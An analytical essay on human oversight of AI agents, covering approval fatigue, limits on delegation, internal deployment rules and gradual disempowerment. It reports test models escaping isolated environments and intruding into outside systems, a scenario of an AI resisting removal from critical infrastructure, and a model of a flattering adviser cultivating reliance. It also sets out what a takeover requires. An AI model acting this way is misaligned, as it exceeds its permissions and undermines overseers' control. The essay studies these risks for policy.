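People who must approve a long series of mostly harmless requests can develop approval fatigue, in which approving becomes a habit and they may eventually stop reading the requests. Each request interrupts their work, and clicking "yes" lets them resume at once. Refusing takes time and usually prevents no harm, because nearly every request is safe.

The best data on whether human overseers catch AI errors comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

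Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone does not show this, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The figure for plans is suggestive, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is much better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The clerk with 400 requests a day would reach that point after an hour.

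The testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them careless. People who expect trouble seem to do better. In a browser game about approving an agent's commands, players missed about a third of the threats over more than 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The players presumably knew there were threats to find, a warning that an office worker approving a routine request doesn't get.

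Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which give it broad access to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic usage study, experienced users relied on automatic approval more than beginners did but didn't intervene much more often.

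Anthropic responded by replacing requests for user approval with an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. The check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans since 14 August 2026. In the experiment, it stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the check had let through, so adding their judgment would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

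In the clerk's office, a check that caught 89% of harmful requests would miss 0.22 a day, about as many as the careful clerk. The programmer Willison points out that it would still fail to prevent 11% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that people are worse at this job than its software. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is less convincing than Anthropic's experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

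Even if an AI check works better than a tired person, using it means delegating the oversight to AI as well as the work.

### Oversight as a justification, and the overseer as a scapegoat

Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do real damage, even if people catch a few errors. He surveyed 41 policies and policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does; 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, as Canada's directive does; and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He finds that the evidence doesn't support any of the three approaches. An agency can avoid the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a superficial human step, officials with discretion often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and no policy in the third group defines "meaningful"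 precisely.

Such rules do damage by making questionable tools acceptable. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. Green thinks this left judges with contradictory guidance. COMPAS has no purpose if it may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, but if it changes sentences, the court's doubts still apply.

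A clerk who catches 20% of the agent's harmful requests is an improvement over no check, because 1.6 get through each day instead of two. But if the company would never have bought the agent without a promise of human approval, the right comparison is with the old arrangement, when there was no agent to make harmful requests, though the people who did its work no doubt made mistakes.

Oversight rules also affect who takes the blame for AI errors. Detroit's police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who had used it. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have been more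 thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had chosen to put the system into use.

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the officers' position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an overseer with little real control can similarly absorb blame to protect the organisation and its supplier. They see the same risk for people who use AI agents, and want builders and employers to share responsibility. For example, they want employers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

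Green would go further and reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm. The public would also have to review and approve the plan. Green's evidence comes mostly from tools that score or classify people. He acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. His proposal allows for such exceptions, because an agency whose staff catch errors could present that as evidence.

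### Repairing oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in 2026 that overseeing agents degrades the overseer. If so, hiring capable people won't be enough, because the job will wear down their attention and skill.

As agents improve, there will be fewer errors to catch, but overseers may catch a smaller share of them. Passi and Singh, like IMDA, warn that people become complacent when an agent is usually right. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agents in the clerk's office become ten times safer, so that only 1 request in 2,000 is harmful, and the clerk relaxes and catches 20% of harmful requests instead of 90%. The clerk now misses 0.16 harmful requests a day, compared with 0.2 before. A clerk who stayed alert would miss only 0.02, so complacency has eliminated more than three-quarters of the possible improvement.

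Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose planted errors, pre-commitment, rotation and role separation as remedies. Most of the evidence on these comes from other kinds of work, or from experiments designed to test something else.

Airport security has long used planted errors. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, airports typically project images of fictional threats onto X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Real bombs are too rare to give screeners this practice and feedback. In an office, eight planted requests a day would test a clerk 40 times a week, enough to tell one who catches 90% from one who catches 20%.

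Planted errors are therefore a good way to measure oversight, and Anthropic's experiment used one to do so. It did not show whether repeated planting makes people more vigilant. Screeners may also learn to spot fake threats that look artificial. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that problem by revealing each planted error right after the clerk's decision, so that nobody blames the agent for it.

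Pre-commitment means settling something before the AI's answer can influence it, for example by writing down what a correct result must contain. It is worth trying because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer often shifted as the agent worked. Two of the experiments included something similar, with discouraging results. The interface that spelled out a task's requirements made people faster but not clearly more accurate. The recruiters and bankers stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before they saw any, and the discriminatory AI still swayed their choices. But this second experiment was not a fair test of pre-commitment, because participants did not have to follow their stated preferences and there was no comparison group that skipped stating them.

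Rotation gives each person short turns. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that long sessions hurt performance, but rotation may only help so much, because testers caught just 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If the clerk performed at that level all day, 1.66 harmful requests would still get through, compared with 1.9 at the level the testers fell to later. Each new person also needs time to understand what is going on, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

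Role separation means that one person runs an agent and another checks it, so that the person who wants the job finished does not also approve it. Software teams seldom do this with agents. Vaughan (2026), in *The Single-Human Oversight Bottleneck*, summarises a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The great majority of these changes had only one human overseer each.

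The study describes current practice and does not test whether adding a second person would catch more harmful requests. That depends on whether the two people miss the same ones. If two clerks each caught 20% of harmful requests independently, 1.28 a day would get past both. If both missed the same requests because those looked routine, 1.6 a day would still get through.

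## Would limits on delegation make a takeover less likely?

Even a reviewer who misses most dangerous requests could hinder a takeover, because a takeover would require many steps. Suppose a misaligned agent needs ten separate approvals, and its reviewers refuse dangerous requests only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did. If each decision is independent, the agent gets all ten approvals 23% of the time. If the reviewers refused 90% of dangerous requests, it would almost never get all ten.

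This assumes that a refusal ends the attempt. If a refusal only blocks one request, the agent can ask again, and the weaker reviewers would approve any given request within two tries 98% of the time. A long series of approvals therefore gives real protection only if a refusal makes someone investigate the agent.

### Four things a misaligned system needs

To seize control, a misaligned AI would need access to important systems, time to act before anyone notices, authority to take irreversible actions, and people who depend on it too much to switch it off.

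This list combines two accounts of how control fails. Bengio and colleagues look at what a system can reach and what it has permission to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* looks at the people around the system. Their power to intervene depends on whether they can see what it does, whether anyone has effective authority to stop it, and how much important functions rely on it.

Suppose an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The agent reads the company's code, designs experiments and starts training runs. Three kinds of rule would affect it differently:

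| What a misaligned agent needs | Approval rule | Permission limit | Ban on full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to consequential systems | A person decides on each new connection | The agent cannot use systems outside its list | The agent keeps its access if someone supervises it |
| Time to act unobserved | The agent works unseen only between approvals | The agent has as much time, but can do less with it | Someone must be able to watch, but may not be watching |
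| Authority for irreversible actions | A person can refuse before the action happens | The company can withhold the authority altogether | A supervisor can stop the agent, perhaps too late |
| People too dependent to switch it off | Reviewers stay in touch with the work, though their skills may fade | The company can keep the agent out of essential functions | The company keeps a supervisor, who may not be able to do the agent's job |

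Permission limits do the most to restrict what an AI agent can access, because they work even when nobody is monitoring it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving a system only the tools and permissions it needs for its task, a long-standing rule in computer security called least privilege. For example, an agent that needs to read social media posts should not have permission to publish them.

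Some permissions lead to others, so a company has to consider everything a tool makes possible. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords may be able to give itself more privileges. An agent allowed to run any code on a machine also has time to act unobserved, since its overseer may not know what it runs. Stix and colleagues think this practically takes the person out of the loop.

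Approval rules are most useful for irreversible actions. If the research agent takes 2,000 actions a day and only five are irreversible, a reviewer who checks just those five can spend more than an hour on each. But it is hard to know which five to check, because an email or an upload may look harmless and still be impossible to take back.

If a ban on full autonomy only requires that some person be able to step in, it does the least to make a takeover less likely. The research agent could keep all its access and authority as long as an engineer had a log and an off-switch. A ban on capable long-term planners, such as Cohen and colleagues propose, would instead try to prevent the dangerous system from existing, so its opportunities to take over would matter less.

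None of these rules does enough about dependence on AI. An off-switch is of limited use to a hospital that cannot run without the AI system it would shut down. Stix and colleagues cite a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

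The hospital would need another way to work while the AI was off, and none of the three rules requires one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but extra running copies of the harmful process make that process harder to interrupt.

Competition may increase dependence on AI even where people see the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects AI to be part of many critical systems, including military ones, within a few years, because adversaries would completely dominate a country that held back.

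### The aims stay the same

Approval rules and permission limits restrict what a misaligned system can do, but they do not correct the misalignment. Permission limits also work only if the system cannot get around them, and a system that can break into computers may gain access that nobody granted. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace capabilities.

Stix and colleagues recommend limits for the near term but doubt they will last. As AI becomes more useful, companies and governments will have stronger reasons to loosen them, and more capable systems may persuade people to grant extra permissions. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think that in most scenarios a loss of control eventually follows.

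This argument is theoretical and comes with no estimate of probability. If it is right, limits on delegation would mainly delay a takeover, which could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make systems safer. Unlike solving misalignment alone, limits can also protect against ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues note could trigger a loss of control too. For example, an agent without access to the power grid can't damage it by accident.

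It is also uncertain how readily AI systems would use an opportunity to escape control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. It rates a loss of control as "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence was broadest for deception. The two available studies on whether systems can copy themselves and survive independently had conflicting results.

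The main weakness of these studies was their artificial settings, so none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review adds that responsible researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, because a realistic experiment would itself be dangerous. Some realistic evidence appeared by accident in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incidents

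On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued against building fully autonomous agents. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that OpenAI had not released, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). They had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data that would help them complete the test. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without identifying its source.

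OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model the company used only internally. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The models included an internal research model, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and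 its testing partner. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

Two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended all cyber tests that could reach the public internet. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests, all built by the same partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

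Both companies had meant to keep their models off the internet, so these were failures of permission limits. OpenAI's models broke through the limit, whereas in the Anthropic cases people had failed to put it in place. The Anthropic models were relying on what their overseers had told them, not defying them.

Better monitoring alone would not have been enough at OpenAI. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that staff had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An approval rule would have helped only if the people who could have intervened had been willing to refuse approval.

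The models lacked the last of the four things a takeover requires. No hospital or power grid relied on a model that was still under test, so the companies could stop their tests with little disruption to anyone else. A similar escape by a system that ran essential services would be harder to end.

These incidents are weak evidence that AI systems seek power. OpenAI describes models trying to solve hard tasks, and Anthropic describes models that mistook real targets for simulated ones. Cyber tests also ask models to attack targets, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models are especially capable of such operations when developers remove their safeguards. Stix and colleagues class the deletion of a database by Replit's agent as a "deviation", too small and too easily contained to count as loss of control. The July incidents probably belong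 in the same category.

The incidents are much better evidence about where the danger can arise. It arose inside AI companies, during testing, and partly from models that no customer could use. A law that protects job applicants from a screening agent would not have applied, nor would a government contract that requires a human to approve benefit refusals.

### AI research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models for more than testing. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work. Still, it shows a large increase in delegation over six months, in the kind of work where a misaligned system might do the most damage.

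*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this work is hard to control. An internal research system may call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter future models. No single checkpoint, such as an output review or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk. An employee might approve a small change to the training code without seeing how it would affect the next model.

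Internal systems also tend to have fewer safeguards. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because researchers get more value from an unrestricted model. Companies may also use a model for months before its release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). A rule that takes effect only at release would not have applied during those six months.

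Pistillo explains that it is an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which can include putting it into service for their own use. But it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper consider the scientific research exemption narrow, but an AI company could argue that few systems fit it better than an agent that only does AI research. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face breach.

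Even if the Act applies, Article 14 would ordinarily not cover the research agent, because AI research is not a listed high-risk use. The code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant, since it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But under the code, providers decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of risks from internal use of their models. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Kwon and Casper point out that both laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and give regulators no independent way to verify what companies report. A federal bill they examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, lists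 loss of control as a concern but could be enforced only when a company releases a system externally.

The state laws mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. As Kwon and Casper describe them, these laws do not limit what an internal system may do without human approval. However, regulators may already have more power than they use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines over 20 legal texts and finds that most use the word "deploy" in a way that could include use inside the company. For comparison, Kwon and Casper mention American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

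### A letter, a waiting period and a ban

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories are notable because their employers gain from moving quickly. They asked for the means to slow development but did not propose a specific pace.

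Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

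Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 January. Under a 90-day wait, the model could not work on its successor until the beginning of April. This temporary permission limit would cover the most sensitive kind of access and apply inside the company, where most existing rules are weak. It would also give evaluators time to look for misalignment before the model could influence its successor.

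Three months may not be enough for that. If Cohen and colleagues are right that a sufficiently capable agent would behave well during tests, the evaluators might find nothing even in a year. The company would also need to keep the model contained during the wait. A waiting period by itself would not have prevented the July incidents, because they happened during testing and a wait would mean more testing. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have prevented them if they had learned of the escapes in late May and had the power to stop the evaluation.

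According to Reason, Representative Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. This ban would go further than a delay, but it would apply only to recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and leave most products alone. It also fits the argument about takeover better than a ban on full autonomy does, because it would prohibit the research agent even if it had an attentive supervisor.

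Much would depend on how the ban defines building. A narrow ban could forbid only a system that designs and trains its successor with no human involvement, which would leave the supervised work included in Anthropic's estimate legal. A broad one could forbid an AI from fixing bugs in training software, which would end a common practice at AI companies. A definition between these would have to distinguish leading research from assisting with it, and Anthropic's attempt to measure this relies on the judgement of its models.

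### Sacks's objections

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Sacks had already objected to the September proposal. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg, says that Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that competing companies could discuss a coordinated slowdown. Sacks replied that making safe products was a basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

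The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost money, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's companies supported the September call, and rules that the biggest companies welcome deserve suspicion. But the charge doesn't fit the waiting period well. If "much stronger" means stronger than the best existing models, the wait would delay the leading company first, and smaller rivals could use those months to catch up.

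An interested party can still be right about a danger, though Sacks also said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was becoming "a panic". The small scale of the July incidents gives his view some support. But people can reasonably worry about what more capable systems would do with the same opportunities, and the studies reviewed so far cannot settle that question.

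Sacks thinks companies should slow down on their own if they need to. But delegation gives companies a competitive advantage, and if a cautious company falls behind, its caution no longer affects the most capable systems. This is the case for an agreement between companies, though an antitrust exemption could also help them agree on other things, such as prices.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Product liability makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, and new European rules on it take effect on 9 December 2026. It could encourage companies to prevent accidents like those in July, where an injured organisation could in principle seek compensation. It is poorly suited to preventing takeover, because a model that a company never sells may not count as a product,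 and after a successful takeover there might be no court able to award damages.

Sacks is more open to audits and called transparency and auditing standards a good idea as long as the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. This overlaps with the outside testing in Amodei's plan, but the two differ over whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop the company. An auditor at OpenAI in late May could have reported that models were escaping, but without authority to halt the evaluation, the auditor would have had to rely on OpenAI, which had decided to continue.

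## Would the same limits slow gradual disempowerment?

An auditor who can halt a dangerous test might help prevent a takeover, but gradual disempowerment can happen through nothing more than ordinary purchases of software that works well. Limits on delegation would slow it only if they preserved whatever gives people influence over institutions now.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have this influence because companies, governments and cultures depend on them, so it doesn't require anyone in charge to be kind. Companies need workers, who can quit or strike, and customers, who can buy elsewhere. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and they need enough consent that they don't have to force everyone to obey. Cultures need people because a song or a belief spreads only if someone repeats it, so ideas that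 badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out.

AI could remove each of these needs. If AI systems do most of the work, companies no longer need most workers, and as wages shrink, companies depend less on ordinary households' spending. A government that taxes AI companies' profits depends less on its citizens' earnings, and if it uses AI administrators and police, it also depends less on their cooperation. When AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, ideas can spread for reasons largely unrelated to whether they benefit anyone.

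People who lose influence in one area normally use their influence in another to get it back. Workers with little bargaining power, for example, can vote for a minimum wage. Kulveit and colleagues think this defence will weaken, because each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion so they can replace more. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to resist those companies. AI also gives the government new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

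*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the claim that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted election results within a decade. Researchers still dispute the size of those effects, so this evidence is weaker than *Memetic Capture* suggests.

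### What a required decision-maker would preserve

Suppose a company replaces 100 invoice clerks with agents, and the law requires a person to approve every payment above €5,000. If five clerks can handle those approvals, the company can obey the law and cut 95 jobs. The five still have some say over the company's spending, but the other 95 have lost their wages and the power to strike, shops have lost some business, and the state has lost the income tax those clerks paid.

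In the economy, requiring a human decision-maker preserves human influence over that decision, but most people's economic influence comes from their work and the money it earns them. The 95 may find other jobs that AI cannot do, as many workers did after earlier waves of automation, and they would then lose little influence. But the approval rule doesn't make that more likely.

Requiring a human decision-maker preserves much more in the state, where needing many people's cooperation is itself a check on power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, and warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that a traditional coup takes many conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might manage one alone.

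The requirement preserves more when it covers more people. Imagine a president who cancels an election and orders the security forces to clear protesters from the capital. If that takes 1,000 police officers, some may refuse or hesitate. If it takes 1,000 drones and ten operators, the president needs only ten loyal people. A law that required "a human decision" before each use of force would treat the two forces alike, because both have a human in the loop.

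*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that disempowerment in the military will involve subtle reductions in human control, which people may not detect until they have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking human control over long periods, but researchers would first need to define what to measure.

Oversight rules are hardest to apply to culture. A publisher could employ editors to approve what its AI systems write, but much of AI's cultural influence comes through recommendations and private conversations. In these, the reader or user is already the human decision-maker, so there is no separate decision for an official to approve.

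*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how such a person might lose control while still making every decision. In each round, the person either follows an AI adviser's message or does what they would have done anyway. Flattering and engaging messages raise the share of rounds in which the person follows the advice. That gives the adviser more influence over events, including over the person's future reliance on it. If the adviser stops cultivating reliance, the share of rounds in which the person follows its advice falls again.

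The paper calls its model a caricature, and the model leaves out that people often use advice to form their own plan. For example, a driver whose navigation app suggests an odd turn may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who do this keep more control than the model implies. But a rule that a person must make the decision is satisfied whether or not they do this, because the driver turns the wheel in both cases.

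### A person who can refuse and a person who only signs

Some of the five clerks who approve large payments may have no real power to stop one. Besides time and attention, a clerk who refuses needs a job that will still exist the next day, and the company has to be able to act on the refusal. If nobody there can still process invoices by hand, the clerks can reject individual payments but cannot realistically make the company stop using the agent.

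The value of being able to refuse is the subject of a formal model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The model treats people and AI as two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is whoever controls it, so the model can also describe a world in which every system follows instructions. It uses three quantities:

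- *x* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people.
- *γ* is the cost that people can impose if cooperation breaks down, also as a fraction of the AI's full output.

If the other party does not care about people, they can stay above their old standard of living only if

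*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive. Under Mohseni's formula, people then need a third of the resources to live as well as before. If the AI could produce half of its full output without people, it would gain up to half by cooperating with them, so a deal that gives them their third is possible. If it could produce 80% without them, it would give up at most 20% for their cooperation. To get their third, people would also have to be able to impose costs worth more than 13% of its full output. Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because a party with enough bargaining power gives up only what it must. As a historical warning, Mohseni cites horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

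Mohseni does not discuss oversight mandates, but the model can be applied to them. A law that requires a human overseer is meant to keep dependence on people high after the technical need for them has gone. For example, an agent that could pay every invoice alone would still need a clerk if the law required one.

Another of Mohseni's results shows why this may not help the clerk. If the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had with no deal. Similarly, if a company can replace a clerk who refuses with one who signs, it doesn't depend on any particular clerk. The legal requirement therefore gives overseers little power unless they are hard to replace. The Platform Work Directive helps by protecting overseers from dismissal for overriding a system. A union or a professional body with its own standards could also help, because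 its members could refuse together.

### Accurate review with less influence

Better oversight would make a takeover harder. It may do nothing about gradual disempowerment, because every decision an overseer approves can be correct.

Suppose 1,000 companies each require a manager to approve any plan to replace staff with agents. Each manager checks the plan carefully and correctly concludes that replacing ten people will save money without harming customers. Together, their decisions eliminate 10,000 jobs. No manager is responsible for the share of national income that goes to wages, or for how much the government depends on taxes from AI companies. Careful review could even speed up disempowerment, since a company will hand over more work to agents if it trusts its checks.

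Influence can also move to whoever prepares the decision. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which democratic procedures survive but power has moved to the systems that generate recommendations. A city council might study three plans for a new road and choose the best. If an AI system had selected those three from 500, it would have had more influence over the road than the councillors, even though they could have rejected all three.

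The paper is a speculative scenario, but it offers a plausible reason why governments might not react. Visible crises take up their attention, so they send emergency relief to a collapsing industry and overlook a slow decline in people's economic role. An oversight rule has the same weakness if it only requires someone to check whether each decision was sound.

To slow this kind of loss, a rule would have to apply to totals as well as single decisions. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for inputs such as labour, chips and power. A government could similarly track how many benefit decisions its officials make without an AI recommendation, and how long a department could operate with its AI switched off.

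### "Mostly stopgaps"

Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in some areas and limit AI systems' ownership of assets. They also suggest taxing AI-generated revenue and using some of the money to support human participation in important sectors. But they expect such measures to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because of the incentive to evade them.

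Their other proposals aim to give people more influence. Examples are faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and could keep up with other AI systems. But Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

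*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more hopeful about law, which it expects to become a key means of keeping commitments to human participation under competitive pressure. The best argument for a mandate over voluntary restraint is that a law binding every company removes the competitive disadvantage of keeping human clerks. The article also suggests that aligned AI systems could represent people in public debates that those people can't follow themselves, although it doubts that we would want AI to replace human participation entirely. If these AI representatives worked well, government would give more weight to people's interests, even though people would take less part in it.

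Mohseni doubts that a law can protect people from disempowerment for long. Once people have lost their leverage, the law still needs an enforcer. That could be another AI system, a constraint built into the AI itself, or the people who control the AI, and in each case the public depends on the enforcer's goodwill. A parliament that no longer relied on its citizens' taxes or labour could repeal the overseer requirement. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding commitments while people still have the power to halt the transition. On this view, a temporary law can be very useful, but only if people use the extra time it gives them.

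*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote. Voters could forbid AI in critical sectors, let an AI corporation grow only if it has a good record, and redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes may also lose their power as the state needs voters less. Neither side has a test that could settle the question in advance, but the voting argument is clearly stronger now than it would be after a long period of delegation to AI.

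*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that restrains it, such as resistance from workers, so society looks passive. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs are at risk now are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. The paper also expects outcomes to vary by place, since Europe has stronger job protection and China's ruling party has tighter control over companies.

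The historical examples only partly support the objection, because by the paper's own account the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But the objection is right that people will react, and limits on delegation are one of the main things they may demand. If they do, their reaction would make disempowerment less likely, but the limits would still be needed. Different rules in different countries would also leave more places for the work to move to.

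Some authors question whether a loss of influence would be so bad. Mohseni cites Barnett's argument that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this argument for people who only want to consume, because they may need few resources to satisfy, but it fails if people also want to be able to correct the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports Bales's distinction between incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. A generous income could protect people from much of the incapacitation, but neither that income nor a clerk's signature on an invoice would give people back their say in humanity's future.

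### What 272 experts expect

The largest relevant survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts are questioned over several rounds to find where they agree. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025 and assessed 24 risks over a five-year horizon.

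One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. The study defines it as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, become less able to shape their lives or grow "cognitively enfeebled". For each risk, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. Examples of a catastrophe include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

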